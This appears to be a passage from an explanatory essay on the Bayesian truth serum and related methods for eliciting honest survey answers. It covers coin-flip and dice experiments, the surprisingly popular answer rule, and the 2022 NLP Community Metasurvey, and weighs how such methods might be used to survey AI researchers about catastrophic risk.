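In a later experiment, Weaver and Prelec paid participants according to their scores without explaining how the scoring worked. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which suggests that they learned from the payments. This is the best evidence that the formula itself can change behaviour. But participants needed repeated questions to learn, and an AI researcher would answer a question about catastrophe once. The temptation to lie was also small, since someone who claimed to recognise all 24 invented items would have earned an extra $2.40.

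Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) used much larger samples in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked online workers to flip a coin five times in private and paid them one cent for each "heads" they reported. Honest workers would have reported about 50% tails. The 2,032 people in the control group reported 43%. Another 1,822 people were told that an algorithm developed by MIT researchers would judge their truthfulness and that the top third would receive a 50-cent bonus. They reported 47%, so the method removed a little over half of the apparent cheating.

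In a second experiment, workers rolled dice and earned more for reporting higher numbers. The truth serum again made the reports more honest, though people still reported too many high rolls. Frank and colleagues also raised the control group's pay to match the bonus, to check whether the bonus alone could explain the results. The higher pay did not make people more honest.

However, Prelec's proof gives people no reason to report a coin flip honestly. Everyone knows that a fair coin lands on tails half the time, so a worker learns nothing about other people's flips from their own. Workers should therefore make the same predictions whatever they flipped, and neither answer should look surprisingly common to them. Something else must have made the workers more honest. Frank and colleagues suggest that it may have been "nothing more than the threat" of an algorithm that measures honesty, and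 that the threat of an angry god might have worked as well.

Frank and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the threat from that of the formula by showing some workers the current information score beside each option. In the dice experiment, this made no significant difference to the individual rolls people reported. In a third experiment, workers chose how much they wanted to earn for answering a quiz, and showing the scores produced a new cluster of people asking for 80 cents. Frank and colleagues treat this as a sign of better information. But someone who can see which answer currently scores highest can pick it whatever they believe, so a survey of AI researchers should not display the scores.

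Both teams paid bonuses to the top third of scorers. Prelec proved that honesty gives the highest *average* score, but a different strategy may give the best chance of reaching the top third. With only one question, as in the example at the start of this section, everyone who said "at least 10%" would rank above everyone who said "below 10%", and the organisers would need a lottery to choose the winners. Asking many questions reduces this problem.

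### Weaker results

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews the truth serum and several related methods, and concludes that evidence of their effect on truth-telling is "limited and generally weak". One difficulty is that most of the methods are too complicated to explain to participants.

Economists have also tried the truth serum on *hypothetical bias*, people's tendency to overstate what they would pay for something. Weaver and Prelec report that it removed this bias in a question about contributing to a public good. The review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) describes another experiment in which it worked for only one of the goods tested. Telling people that their answers might have real consequences worked better, making their answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who faced a real decision.

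*Eliciting health beliefs* notes that the extra questions, which ask respondents to predict other people's answers, take more mental effort and make a survey less transparent. ESPAI participants type a percentage, but the truth serum would need a set of ranges, with a prediction for each. Someone who has barely thought about extinction would have to guess what share of the field puts the risk below 1%, between 1% and 5%, and so on. Some would give up, which would add to non-response.

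### Versions for smaller groups

Prelec's original paper included a second formula, for groups as small as three, that leaves out the answers of the two people being compared. In 2012, Jens Witkowski and David Parkes published a different solution for yes-or-no questions, the *robust* Bayesian truth serum. It still assumes a common prior but works with three or more people.

Suppose Ines answers the question about a 10% risk in a very small survey. The organisers take one colleague's prediction of how many people will answer "at least 10%", say 30%. They then adjust this prediction by its distance from 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which here is 30 points. If Ines answered "at least 10%", they raise the prediction to 60%, and if she answered "below 10%", they lower it to 0%. They use the adjusted number as a forecast of a third person's answer and pay Ines according to the forecast's quadratic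 score.

Ines does best if the adjustment moves the forecast in the right direction. If she thinks the third person has more than a 30% chance of saying "at least 10%", then 60% is closer to her estimate than 0% is. Her own concern is evidence that others are concerned, so under the assumptions she will think the colleague's 30% is too low. A sceptic will think it is too high and prefer the downward move.

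*Choice-matching*, a later method that Prelec helped to develop, is easier to explain. Respondents choose an answer and predict how everyone will answer, and organisers score the predictions for accuracy. Each person's payment depends partly on their own prediction and partly on the average accuracy of the people who chose the same answer. Ines thinks her own predictions are the best available and expects people who share her opinion to predict much as she does, so she wants to be in their group and answers honestly to join it. Like-minded AI researchers might not predict so similarly, because a worried researcher at a company where everyone is worried may predict very differently from an equally worried academic.

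### The surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy published a related rule in 2017 that uses the same two questions to find the *correct* answer to a factual question. It selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if most people chose another. MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page describes work applying this family of methods to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting.

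Suppose 65 people out of 100 think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they predict that 75% will agree. The other 35 know that the capital is Harrisburg, but they also know that the mistake is common, so they predict that 65% will say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 71.5%, but only 65% chose it, so "not Philadelphia" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is right. The method works here because the people who knew the answer also expected most others to get it wrong.

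*Machine Truth Serum* (2019) states the rule as a comparison between an answer's actual share and the plain average of its predicted shares. The rule needs no payments. It assumes that people answer sincerely and is used to find the best-supported answer, whereas the truth serum is used to encourage sincere answers. *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021) also treats accuracy and sincerity as separate problems. It first assumes that everyone tells the truth and works out how to find the right answer, then adds payments that make truth-telling an equilibrium.

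The rule works in the Pennsylvania example because some people know the answer and can predict other people's mistake. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about extinction risk, though worried researchers and sceptics each think they understand the other side's error. If "at least 10%" were surprisingly popular among AI researchers, that might only show that one camp keeps quieter in public, so it would be a mistake to present the result as the wisdom of the crowd.

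### What language researchers predicted about one another

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey that collected both opinions and meta-predictions from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The NLP Community Metasurvey ran in May and June 2022. It aimed to reach the 6,323 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years, and 327 of them (about 5%) took part.

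Respondents agreed or disagreed with a list of statements and then predicted what share of the target group would agree, choosing among five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. One statement was that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed. The average prediction was 37%, as reported in the conference version (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2023).

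The near-perfect match isn't because respondents always judged their field well. On other statements they were badly wrong:

| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field should make more use of neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 73% | 57% |
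| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Individual guesses were also poor. Respondents who felt completely confident in their predictions were off by an average of 21 percentage points, and the most accurate group, who felt only slightly confident, were off by 18.5. On the catastrophe statement, individual errors happened to cancel out.

This result is some evidence that language researchers do not greatly underestimate how many of their colleagues take catastrophe seriously. It is much weaker evidence about whether they answered sincerely. Suppose 45% privately found a catastrophe plausible, but one in five of them denied it on the form. The survey would record 36% agreement. Colleagues used to hearing such denials would predict about 36%, so the gap between predicted and recorded agreement would be close to zero despite the denials.

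Michael and colleagues did not use the truth serum. They donated $10 to charity for each respondent, whatever the respondent answered, so nobody gained by being honest. The published averages are also unsuitable for calculating truth-serum scores, because they are ordinary means of the midpoints of the ranges and Prelec's formula needs geometric means. Using them gives −0.03 for agreeing and 0.02 for disagreeing. But if 25% of respondents had chosen the lowest range and 35%, 25%, 10% and 5% had chosen the successively higher ones, the ordinary mean would be 37%, as in the survey, while the geometric mean would be 30%. Agreeing would then score higher than disagreeing, 0.19 to 0.11, even though it seemed slightly less common than predicted. In any case, with 327 respondents, the 36% figure for agreeing has a margin of error of about 5 points.

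The wording creates further doubt. Some respondents told the organisers that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected to the idea that AI systems make decisions. "Plausible" could mean a 1% chance to one person and a 30% chance to another. Michael and colleagues suggest reading the answers as something between sincere beliefs and "signaling behavior", since agreeing with a strongly worded statement can be a way of taking sides. They argue that such problems affect the predictions equally, so comparing the answers with the predictions is still useful. That is reasonable for the wording but doesn't hold for selection, because respondents predicted the views of active authors in general, while the 36% comes from the one in twenty who took part, many of whom had heard about the survey on Twitter.

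### Missing researchers and career costs

Non-response can make an answer look surprisingly common even when nobody is hiding anything. Suppose 30% of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more, and everyone knows it. If these researchers are 1.9 times as likely as their colleagues to take part in a survey, they will make up 45% of respondents. Their answer will score 0.41, as in the example at the start of this section. An analyst could easily conclude that researchers are more worried than they admit to one another, when in fact the worried researchers were just more likely to take part.

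The organisers could ask respondents to predict the survey's results instead of the field's opinion, but then respondents would have to guess who else would take part. The truth serum's payments also can't reach people who never open the survey, or persuade someone like Dietterich who objects to the questions.

For researchers who do respond, the incentive is small. In the example, Ines expected to score about 0.16 points more by being honest than by lying. If the organisers paid $100 a point, honesty would be worth $16 to her. Suppose she thinks an honest answer has a one in a thousand chance of leaking and losing her a job worth $200,000. Her expected loss is $200, and the organisers would have to pay more than $1,200 a point to outweigh it. Anonymity is a much cheaper remedy because it reduces the expected loss directly. If she trusts it completely, $16 might be enough to stop her from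 entering a respectable number out of habit.

In the coin and dice experiments, everyone had a reason to lie in the same direction. Frank and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how the method performs when people want to distort their answers in opposite directions, giving the example of Democrats and Republicans answering a polarised question. AI researchers could face similarly opposed pressures if some work in a sceptical university department and others at an AI safety organisation.

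A test on AI researchers would need at least three randomly assigned groups, all answering anonymously and making predictions. One would receive an ordinary payment. Another would receive the same payment and a request to be honest. The third would receive the request and a payment based on truth-serum scores. If the second and third groups gave similar answers, the organisers could drop the truth-serum scoring and just ask people to be honest. Like the test of anonymity, this test would need harmless comparison questions and about 1,000 people in each group.
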